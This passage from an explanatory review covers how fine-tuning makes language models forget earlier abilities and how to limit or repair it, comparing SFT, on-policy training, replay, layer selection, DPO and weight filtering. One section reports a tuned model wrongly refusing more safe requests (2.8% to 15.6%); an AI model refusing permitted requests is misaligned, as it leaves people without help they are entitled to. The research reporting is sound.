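Joshi and colleagues challenge the claim that on-policy data is what prevents forgetting. They argue that earlier comparisons often used SFT settings that were too aggressive. The earlier example of two SFT settings with similar gains but a 9.27-point gap in retention comes from their training of Qwen2.5-7B on tool use. The setting that led to less forgetting had a lower learning rate and a smaller batch size (the number of examples used for each update). Its gain was 1.03 points smaller, a difference of one question on the 97-question tool-use test.

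Joshi and colleagues also reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting from SFT. In the original experiment, SFT on MMLU raised Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its performance elsewhere by 38.5 points, while GRPO raised the MMLU score by 14.6 points with no loss elsewhere. With different settings, Joshi and colleagues got SFT to match GRPO's gain with essentially no loss.

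The main comparison is between supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from the same example answers. In SDFT, the model writes its own answer to a question. A slowly updated copy of the model, which is also given the example answer, then assigns a probability to every possible next token at each step of the model's answer. Training moves the model's own probabilities towards those of the copy. The model therefore learns from the example without having to copy its wording.

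Joshi and colleagues ran both methods on Qwen2.5-7B at many settings and chose the version with the highest sum of gain and retention change. These are the results in points, with the loss averaged over nine categories of earlier ability.

| New task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
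| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equal on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. With losses limited to 3 points, SFT gained 7.3 points there and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, although it too forgot a lot at high rates.

On-policy training still has an advantage, but it is not required for keeping old abilities. It seems to be less sensitive to poorly chosen settings, and it can help on tasks that SFT can learn only by changing the model a lot. The experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues on the 3-billion-parameter model had already compared each method across many settings, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat it. Its result still counts in favour of reinforcement learning, unless the SFT settings it tried left out the gentlest ones.

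The two papers may also agree more than they appear to. If SFT at a low learning rate stays close to the original model in KL divergence, it should forget little by Shenfeld and colleagues' account. Measuring the KL divergence between the retuned SFT models and the original would test this.

### Finding good settings without testing everything

Joshi and colleagues measured most of the losses in tasks where the model has to write an answer, such as coding, maths, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Multiple-choice scores were fairly stable, even in some badly damaged models. A developer who uses only multiple-choice tests to pick a learning rate could easily pick one that is too high.

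Neither the loss on the new task nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished the damaging training runs from the safe ones, so the developer has to test old abilities directly, though perhaps not all of them. On the chemistry task, the researchers identified three tests (MMLU, a maths benchmark and a test of harmful requests) that led to the same choice of settings as all nine categories. The same three tests also led to the right choice for tool use and the bar exam.

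They also describe a shorter search, in which the developer starts with the smallest batch size and a mid-range learning rate. If the average loss is more than 2 points, she tries a lower rate, and otherwise a higher one, halving the range each time. She then checks whether a larger batch does better. The search took 4 runs per task instead of 21 and found the best setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, the setting it chose was 2.72 points worse than the best one on the combined score.

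The JSON developer would also need to add tests of French and refusals, with a separate limit for each.

### Learning rates in a small model

Cho and colleagues provide the clearest results on learning rate for a small model. They ran SFT on Qwen3-1.7B with 1,024 examples from C-STANCE, a three-way classification task, and tested four other abilities: school science questions, working out what a pronoun refers to, everyday physical reasoning, and simple arithmetic. Retained accuracy, as before, is the share of initially correct answers that are still correct.

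| Learning rate | Gain on new task | Mean change, other tasks | Worst change, other tasks | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | +12.01 | −0.10 | −0.49 | 97.02% |
| 0.0000003 | +3.32 | −0.73 | −2.15 | 94.65% |
| 0.000001 | +10.45 | −1.98 | −9.57 | 89.60% |
| 0.000003 | +9.67 | −3.03 | −19.63 | 82.22% |
| 0.00001 | −2.05 | −28.00 | −63.18 | 32.88% |

Retention fell steadily as the learning rate rose. At 0.000003, the mean change was only −3 points, but one of the four abilities had lost nearly 20 points. At the highest rate, the model got worse even at the task it was being trained on, so the loss in retention reflects a failed run rather than a trade-off between learning and retention.

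The gains are less reliable because each row averages only two seeds. The low gain in the second row has a standard error of about 5 points, and there is no obvious reason for the model to learn less at that rate than at the rates on either side.

Chen and colleagues trained their two small models at a learning rate of 0.0001, ten times the highest rate in this table. The tasks and batch sizes differ, but a rate this high could account for much of the forgetting they attribute to SFT. They list only one rate for each model, so they apparently used the same rate for GRPO, which did less damage. This again suggests that reinforcement learning tolerates high learning rates better than SFT does.

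A lower learning rate is not always enough. Chen and colleagues also tried Self-SFT at a tenth of their usual rate. The model forgot less, but it didn't reach the same accuracy on the target, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. *Forgetting in Language Models* found that, in tiny models, halving an already low learning rate roughly doubles the number of steps needed to reach the same result and reduces forgetting only a little further.

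### Replay

Replay mixes old kinds of examples into the new training data. Replayed tasks usually cover only a small part of what a model can do, so Cho and colleagues tested whether replay also protects tasks that are left out.

They replayed four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school maths, everyday situations and yes-or-no reading questions. One version used real examples, and another used questions and answers that a frozen copy of the model wrote before training began. They then tested the four abilities from the learning-rate experiment, none of which appeared in the replay.

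When Qwen3-4B learned C-STANCE without replay, its average score on the four omitted tasks fell by 4.34 points. With replay from a single benchmark, it fell by 3.99 points. With replay from all four benchmarks, it rose by 0.86 points when the replay examples were real and by 1.07 points when the model had written them. The gain on C-STANCE was close to 28 points in every case.

Replaying a wider range of benchmarks also helped in a second experiment, which trained three Qwen3 models on medical questions. When all four benchmarks were replayed, the model with 0.6 billion parameters kept 88.70% of its initially correct answers on the omitted tasks, the 1.7-billion model kept 93.28% and the 4-billion model kept 96.01%. Replaying either of two pairs of benchmarks gave results 3 to 4 points lower. Telling the model about the new task and letting it choose two benchmarks to replay worked better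 than choosing at random, but only at 4 billion parameters.

The omitted tasks were quite similar to the replayed ones. School maths resembles simple arithmetic, and three of the four omitted tests are multiple-choice, as are several of the replayed ones. These results therefore don't show that replaying maths and general knowledge would protect French or refusals, so the JSON developer should include examples of both French and refusals.

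Replay can also slow learning if it replaces new examples. Qwen3-4B gained 1.17 points on medical questions after training on 256 of them. When Cho and colleagues replaced 59 of these with replay questions that the model had answered itself, the gain fell to 0.49 points, and the largest loss on an omitted task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points. The experiment used only two seeds, and both gains are very small.

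The item flips mentioned earlier also came from the version without replay, where losses and gains on the omitted tasks left a net change of only 0.05 points. Random sampling is unlikely to be the main cause of the flips, because three of the four tests score the model's probabilities for fixed answers instead of text it generates. Training may have changed answers the model was already unsure of.

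### Replaying pretraining data

Most developers can't get a model's original pretraining text, which would be a natural choice for replay. Lin and colleagues used OpenLLaMA partly because its pretraining data is public. They added up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. Replay still did worse than weight averaging on commonsense and translation, though it did better on reading comprehension. They suggest that the replay text was too small a sample, at about 0.03% of the original data.

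*Forgetting in Language Models* reports much better results, perhaps because of how it uses the text. Its training objective is

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the replay. One choice for $L_{\text{replay}}$ is the ordinary pretraining loss, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of the replay text. Another is the KL divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities and the new model's.

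Suppose the original model gives two possible next tokens a probability of 50% each. If the replay text contains the first token, the ordinary loss pushes the model towards it, even if the model hasn't changed. These pushes cancel out over enough text that the original model wrote, but in a small batch they add noise. The KL penalty compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, so it has no effect on an unchanged model.

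The paper tests both on the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, training it to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. For replay, the model wrote its own text after receiving only the marker that begins a document. Although it was a chat model, it produced stories, code and scientific abstracts much like pretraining text. The paper also tries pretraining text from another model, Olmo 3. With either kind of text, the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. The ordinary loss on the Olmo text caused more forgetting than no replay, possibly because the model was now learning a second new kind of text.

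This method is promising for a developer without access to the original data, and it also let smaller models train at a high learning rate without much forgetting. But the tests on the Llama model were all multiple choice, and a model writing stories and abstracts is unlikely to produce many refusals. To protect refusals, the developer could apply the same KL penalty to harmful requests and the original model's answers to them. Kaczér and colleagues showed that a penalty that also covers the new task can make that task harder to learn, so the developer should keep JSON requests out of the replay set.

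### Training only some layers

In *Where to Adapt Matters*, Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduce forgetting by choosing which layers to train. Before training, they run examples of the new task through the model and measure how much each layer changes the direction of its input. They then add LoRA's trainable matrices only to the layers that change the direction most. These layers are usually near the start and end of the model, and they tend to be the ones where a small weight change has the largest effect on the new task.

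They trained Llama models on 10,000 maths problems and compared this method with LoRA applied to every layer. They also tested two penalties on changes to the weights. L2-SP penalises all changes equally, while EWC penalises changes more in weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Each table cell gives average accuracy on three maths tests, then on three commonsense tests.

| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
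|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.6 / 33.4 | 55.0 / 59.1 |
| LoRA in every layer | 51.8 / 25.8 | 65.8 / 43.8 |
| LoRA with L2-SP | 46.2 / 29.8 | 65.2 / 52.5 |
| LoRA with EWC | 51.9 / 27.5 | 65.2 / 50.9 |
| LoRA in selected layers | 52.2 / 31.8 | 66.9 / 58.1 |

In the larger model, training selected layers prevented nearly all of the loss and improved maths slightly more than ordinary LoRA did. The smaller model's result is harder to interpret because that model started close to chance on the commonsense tests. After ordinary LoRA, it scored 22.8% on a four-option science test, below chance, so it may not have been answering in the expected form.

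The table has one result per method. Given what Joshi and colleagues found about learning rates, Pang and colleagues' method would need to beat ordinary LoRA at several learning rates, with equal gains in maths, before a developer could be confident that the benefit comes from the choice of layers.

### How far these results apply to DPO

Most of this evidence comes from SFT or reinforcement learning. Like SFT, DPO usually trains on answers collected in advance, but it also uses dispreferred answers and a reference model. It is not obvious which of these matters more for forgetting.

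On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with a version of SimPO, a method similar to DPO but without a reference model. The preferred answers came from the SFT data, and the dispreferred answers were wrong answers from another model. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. A simple on-policy method that trained the model only on its own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Training on the model's current answers therefore limited forgetting, but learning from bad answers did not do so by itself.

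This seems to conflict with the earlier results from Zhang, Basirat and Elliott and from Thede and colleagues, in which DPO did much less damage than SFT. But Zhang, Basirat and Elliott built their preference pairs from the model's own answers and used a far lower learning rate for DPO than for SFT, and either difference could explain the better retention. The reference model could also explain it, although the earlier example with the two JSON answers showed that the DPO loss alone doesn't stop a model from drifting.

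Lin and colleagues found that DPO had a smaller alignment tax than the other preference methods they tested, and that averaging improved its trade-off too. They also averaged Zephyr-7B-β, a released model trained with DPO, with its version from before DPO, using different ratios for different layers. Its reading score rose from 37.47 to 38.93 and its translation score from 36.55 to 37.23, while its commonsense score barely changed. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.10% to 9.32%, a difference of about one standard error, so there is no sign that averaging undid the preference training. The gains on the other tests are small, and without the scores from before DPO it isn't possible to tell how much of the alignment tax averaging removed.

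Joshi and colleagues leave DPO an open question, but their warning about settings very likely applies to it. The learning rate and β both affect how much DPO changes the model, so comparing it with SFT at only one value of each would prove little.

The developer could run a version of this experiment on her own model. She would build one set of JSON pairs from another model's answers and a second from her own model's answers. For a third set, her model would write new answers before each pass through the data. She would train on each set at several learning rates, then compare performance on French, refusals and arithmetic between models with equal gains in valid JSON. If training on her model's own answers causes less forgetting at every level of gain, the benefit of on-policy data extends to DPO. If the difference disappears at low learning rates, she can use whichever pairs are easiest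 to collect.

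## What released models lost and whether it can be recovered

Harmon and colleagues audited models that developers had already released, whereas most of the experiments so far trained models to test them. They compared answers question by question for almost 30 pairs, each made up of one model before and after a stage of training, using the correction for guessing described earlier. They split 12 multiple-choice benchmarks into close to 100 subtests and sorted these into nine groups, including logic, language, and science and technology.

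### How much the released models forgot

The audit covers three kinds of training. Instruction tuning turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. Domain training continues pretraining on text from one field, such as code. Reasoning training, by SFT or reinforcement learning, teaches a model to write out long chains of reasoning. The table gives selected results as percentages of the questions, averaged over the groups.

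| Training | Model | Known before | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1, 8B | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Domain: code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 50.9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| Domain: maths | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 60.4 | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 distilled Llama, 8B | 54.5 | 9.3 | 15.4 |
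| Reasoning, little data | s1.1, 7B | 62.1 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, much data | OpenThinker3, 7B | 62.1 | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, much data | Nemotron coding model, 7B | 62.4 | 17.7 | 6.7 |
| Reasoning, much data | OpenMath2, 8B | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |

All but four of the audited models lost 13% or less of the correct answers they gave before fine-tuning. The four exceptions all specialise in maths or code, and the worst, OpenMath2, lost more than half. Instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models usually gained at least as many correct answers as they lost, while domain-trained models mostly lost more than they gained.

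The losses were largest in the groups that the researchers call culture and knowledge. After instruction tuning, Llama lost 25.3% of the answers in culture and 20.6% in knowledge, but only 5.9% in science and technology. These group names are misleading. Culture consists of two BBH tasks, one about sports and one about recommending films, and knowledge includes an object-counting task and a reading comprehension test. Most of the exam questions on history, law and medicine are in other groups, where the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama models lost between 4% and 9%. The researchers also grouped subtests whose scores moved in similar ways, which makes the differences between groups look sharper. The results therefore don't show that these models forgot facts about culture in general.

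The largest gains were in maths. Instruction tuning added 16% to 19% in the Qwen2.5 and Llama models, and reasoning training added up to 35%. Part of this probably comes from a difference in prompts. Most of the maths subtests come from MMLU, where the pretrained models answered without writing out their reasoning and the chat models reasoned first. When both models in a pair answered without reasoning, even Qwen2.5-Math, which had extra maths training, gained only 4.3% in maths and lost 7.5%. The s1.1 models gained 9% to 12% in maths, and this comparison is cleaner because their starting models also reasoned before answering.

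### The effect of model size

Larger models generally lost less knowledge. With instruction tuning, the loss in the Qwen2.5 family fell from 8.5% at 3 billion parameters to 6.7% at 32 billion. As a share of each model's original knowledge, the loss fell from about 17% to about 9%.

By the same calculation, the share of its knowledge that Qwen2.5-Coder lost in domain training fell from about 13% to 9% as its size rose from 3 to 32 billion parameters. The raw losses were 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4%, from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady decline.

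Larger models also tended to gain less from instruction tuning, partly because they had fewer wrong answers left to correct. (One sentence in the paper says that gains rise with size, but its tables show the opposite.)

These results give some reason to expect more forgetting in a 2-billion-parameter model, but no audited model was that small. However, Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work by Luo and colleagues, who found that forgetting increased with size between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The effect of size may well depend on the training method.

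### Why the losses can't be traced to one behaviour

Developers usually train a released model on a mixture of data that they often don't publish. Llama's instruction tuning could have included conversation, code, maths and refusals, so nobody outside the company can tell which of these made the model worse at recommending films. The audit's results therefore can't fill even one row of a cross-effect matrix. Each released model also comes from a single training run, with no copy trained on something else for comparison.

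Differences between released models can still suggest explanations. OpenThinker3 and the smaller Nemotron coding model started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model. OpenThinker3 trained on a broader mixture and lost 8.4%, while the Nemotron model trained mostly on code and lost 17.7%. OpenThinker3's broader data may have worked like replay. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the Nemotron model often wrote its answers in a form that was hard to score.

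### Why laboratory studies find larger losses

Some experiments described earlier found much greater damage. Chen and colleagues, for example, measured an average loss of 38.5 points on other tasks after SFT on MMLU questions. Such experiments often use narrow data, and sometimes a high learning rate. A company preparing a release can mix in other data, test many versions and discard the bad ones.

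Another likely reason is that the audit used only multiple-choice questions. Joshi and colleagues found that scores on such questions can stay fairly stable in badly damaged models. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* tested 16 popular maths and coding models from Hugging Face on tasks that require written answers. The maths models averaged 52.7 on IFEval, down from 71.3 for the models they started from, and the coding models averaged 45.1, down from 75.0. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the coding models fell from 95.9 to 62.2.

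One 14-billion-parameter Nemotron coding model lost 73.4 points on CoQA, while the audit recorded a loss of only 14.9% for a model that appears to be from the same series. So the audit found mild losses partly because of what it measured, and a released model may follow instructions less well than its predecessor.

### Answers that return with a different prompt

A model that answers a question wrongly after training may still have the relevant knowledge. When Harmon and colleagues gave the Qwen2.5-Coder models questions in a chat format without examples, the models seemed to have forgotten a great deal. This was largely because of the scoring problem described earlier, in which code obscures the answer. The models showed much less forgetting when the prompt included a few worked examples.

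The weights were the same in both tests, so the models must still have had the knowledge that reappeared. The examples showed the expected format and didn't contain the answers to the test questions.

In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan showed that changing the prompt could restore abilities that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. They argued that fine-tuning changes which task the model infers from a prompt, without erasing its ability to do the others. If the developer's model answers a French question with an English JSON object, it may have inferred the wrong task. An easy check would be to add a few French questions with French answers to the prompt.

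If an ability returns without new training on it, the earlier training did not erase it. Failing to recover the ability doesn't show that it was erased, because a different prompt might have worked. A recovery that involves more training or changes to the weights is harder to interpret, because those changes could have created the ability anew.

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a test of whether retraining recovers old knowledge or teaches it again. The researchers trained a model on one set of facts, then on another. Its accuracy on the first set dropped from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of the second training. They then retrained it on half of the first set, and its accuracy on the other half recovered too. The facts were about invented people, so learning one person's details could not teach the model another's. The researchers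 concluded that the model had not lost the knowledge.

### How new facts can hide old ones

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this kind of forgetting can happen. They taught a small model facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. For each kind of fact, such as a hometown, they took group A's answers from one half of the possible answers and group B's from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose answers all came from group B's half.

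The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined. The new training data did not include group A, so the facts that returned must have survived the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of group A declined slowly from the start.

The researchers split the change in each old fact's token scores (logits) into two parts:

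$$z_a(t) - z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t).$$

Here $z_a(t)$ is the list of scores for fact $a$ at training step $t$, $c(t)$ is the average change for all of group A's facts of the same kind, and $v_a(t)$ is whatever is particular to that fact.

Suppose the right answer is Boston, with a score of 6, and the highest-scoring city in group B's half is Lyon, with 4. If training adds 3 to the score of every city in group B's half, Lyon comes first with 7, although the model still ranks Boston above every other city in Boston's half. Subtracting the shared change puts Boston back in first place. In the experiment, subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

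The model recovers because its normalisation layers rescale each activation to a fixed size, so a large shared change leaves less room for the part of the activation that identifies a particular fact. This does no harm while the model is still wrong about the new people. Once it has learned their details, it needs that room, so further training reverses the shared change.

The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a released model in the size range discussed here. Palit and colleagues trained it on new facts and tested it on real facts it had answered correctly before. The old facts partly came back with more training when the new ones were random details about invented people, but never recovered on their own when the new ones were the manufacturers of real products.

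The researchers then calculated how training had changed each weight matrix and removed the strongest single direction of that change from the weights. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more of the old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

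JSON training might cause a similar collapse because nearly all the preferred answers begin with the same few characters. Nobody has tested this, and the experiments covered only factual recall.

### Filtering the change in the weights

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, repair a tuned model using only its weights and those of the original. For each matrix, they subtract the original weights from the tuned ones and write the difference as a sum of separate directions, each with a strength $s_i$. They keep the strong directions and discard the rest:

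$$W_{\text{repaired}} = W_{\text{original}} + \sum_{s_i > \tau} s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Here $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unit vectors that define direction $i$. For a square matrix, the threshold $\tau$ is about 2.86 times the median strength. If the median is 0.1, the method keeps a direction with strength 0.9 and discards one with strength 0.2. In one matrix of a Llama model, it kept 30 of 3,072 directions. The repair requires no training and takes at most three minutes on one graphics processor.

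Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with SFT on seven tasks each, then ran nine other benchmarks on each tuned model. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 points and 55 rose by at least 3. The table shows some of the Qwen results, along with those from averaging the original and tuned weights equally.

| Trained on | Tested on | Original | Tuned | Repaired | Averaged |
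|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Medical questions | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.4 |
| Medical questions | GSM8K | 93.0 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 85.9 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | Winogrande | 63.9 | 89.7 | 89.5 | 85.8 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | ARC-Challenge (science) | 86.4 | 63.1 | 74.2 | 80.6 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | StrategyQA | 71.8 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 75.0 |

Medical training cut the arithmetic score from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the repair brought it back to 81.6% without any maths examples. Across all the damaged scores, the repair recovered 80.9% of the loss on average. Some scores recovered only partly, such as the science score after training on Winogrande.

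The repaired models also kept 97.3% of the tuned models' scores on the target tasks, but the share of the improvement they kept can be much lower. On StrategyQA, the repaired Qwen model kept 98% of the tuned score but only 64% of the 5-point improvement.

Averaging recovered 76.3% of the losses and kept 97.5% of the target scores, nearly as good as filtering on both measures. Filtering kept more of the improvements on other benchmarks, 73.1% compared with 55.8% for averaging. On the paper's combined measure for each task, filtering was better or tied on all seven Qwen tasks, while averaging was better on four of the seven Llama tasks.

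The repair also usually moved refusal rates back toward those of the original model. Training on Winogrande lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the repair raised it to 84.0%. Another kind of training raised the share of safe requests that Qwen wrongly refused from 2.8% to 15.6%, and the repair lowered it to 4.0%. But medical training raised Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests from 95.0% to 99.5%, and the repair lowered it to 91.5%, below the original rate.

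These results show that a model can have both the new skill and most of its original arithmetic ability. They are weaker evidence that the tuned weights still held that ability, because the repair restores much of the original model. The experiments also used only one training seed for each task.

Abro and Tahir attribute the damage to noise in the many weak directions, so they keep only the strongest ones. Palit and colleagues instead restored old facts by removing the strongest direction. Both may be right, because the studies measured different abilities after different kinds of training. Applying both edits to the same tuned model would show whether the two kinds of damage occur together.

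The filter would do almost nothing for a developer who used LoRA. A rank-16 LoRA update has only 16 directions with any strength, so the median strength in a large matrix is zero and the filter keeps all 16. The developer could still use averaging.

### Repairs that leave the tuned weights alone

*SFT-as-Context*, the source of the IFEval results above, also proposes a remedy that doesn't change any weights. The tuned model answers first, then the original model reads that answer and writes the final one. This raised the coding models' average IFEval score from 45.1 to 74.8, while their score on a coding benchmark fell only from 55.5 to 53.4.

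The method also helped models answer in the user's language. After the researchers trained three models on English descriptions of meals, the share of answers in the user's own language fell from 77.3% to 1.9%. Letting the original model write the final answer raised it to 73.7%. This may be practical for someone who can run two models, but it doesn't show what the tuned model has kept.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, add a small network beside the tuned model. It reads the model's internal activity and adds a correction just before the model chooses each token:

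$$h_{\text{repaired}} = h_{\text{tuned}} + \lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}.$$

The side network sets $\lambda(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each prompt $x$. Training pushes it towards 1 on general questions and towards 0 on the task the model was tuned for, where the tuned model's answers should stay the same. A second network generates the side network for each new model, using the difference between the tuned and original models' activity on 150 general prompts.

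The researchers tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which they had tuned with LoRA. The main test used three tasks that the generating network had not seen. The repaired models reached 93.4% of the original models' average on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the tuned models' scores on their target tasks. Before the repair, the tuned models scored about 82% of the original general average, so the repair recovered roughly three fifths of the lost general performance.

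Not all of that improvement is recovery, because the researchers trained the repair on examples from the same general benchmarks or similar data. After one kind of tuning, the repaired Qwen scored 70.4 on ARC-Challenge, compared with 51.4 for the original model. Using the same side network for every tuned Qwen model lowered the general average by only 2.24 points, which suggests much of the repair was not specific to what each model had lost.

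Some of the results still suggest that a tuned model can keep an ability it no longer shows. Training Qwen to recognise requests to a voice assistant cut its score on a hard maths test from 39.3 to zero, and the repair raised it to 35.8. The side network has only about 10 million parameters, so it is unlikely to have learned that much maths. It probably relied on maths that the tuned model could still do.

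Llama's MMLU score fell from 64.0 to 28.1 after training on legal contracts, and the repair raised it only to 28.4, which is close to chance. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may retain the knowledge but no longer pick the matching answer letter. Adding worked examples to the prompt could help show which happened.
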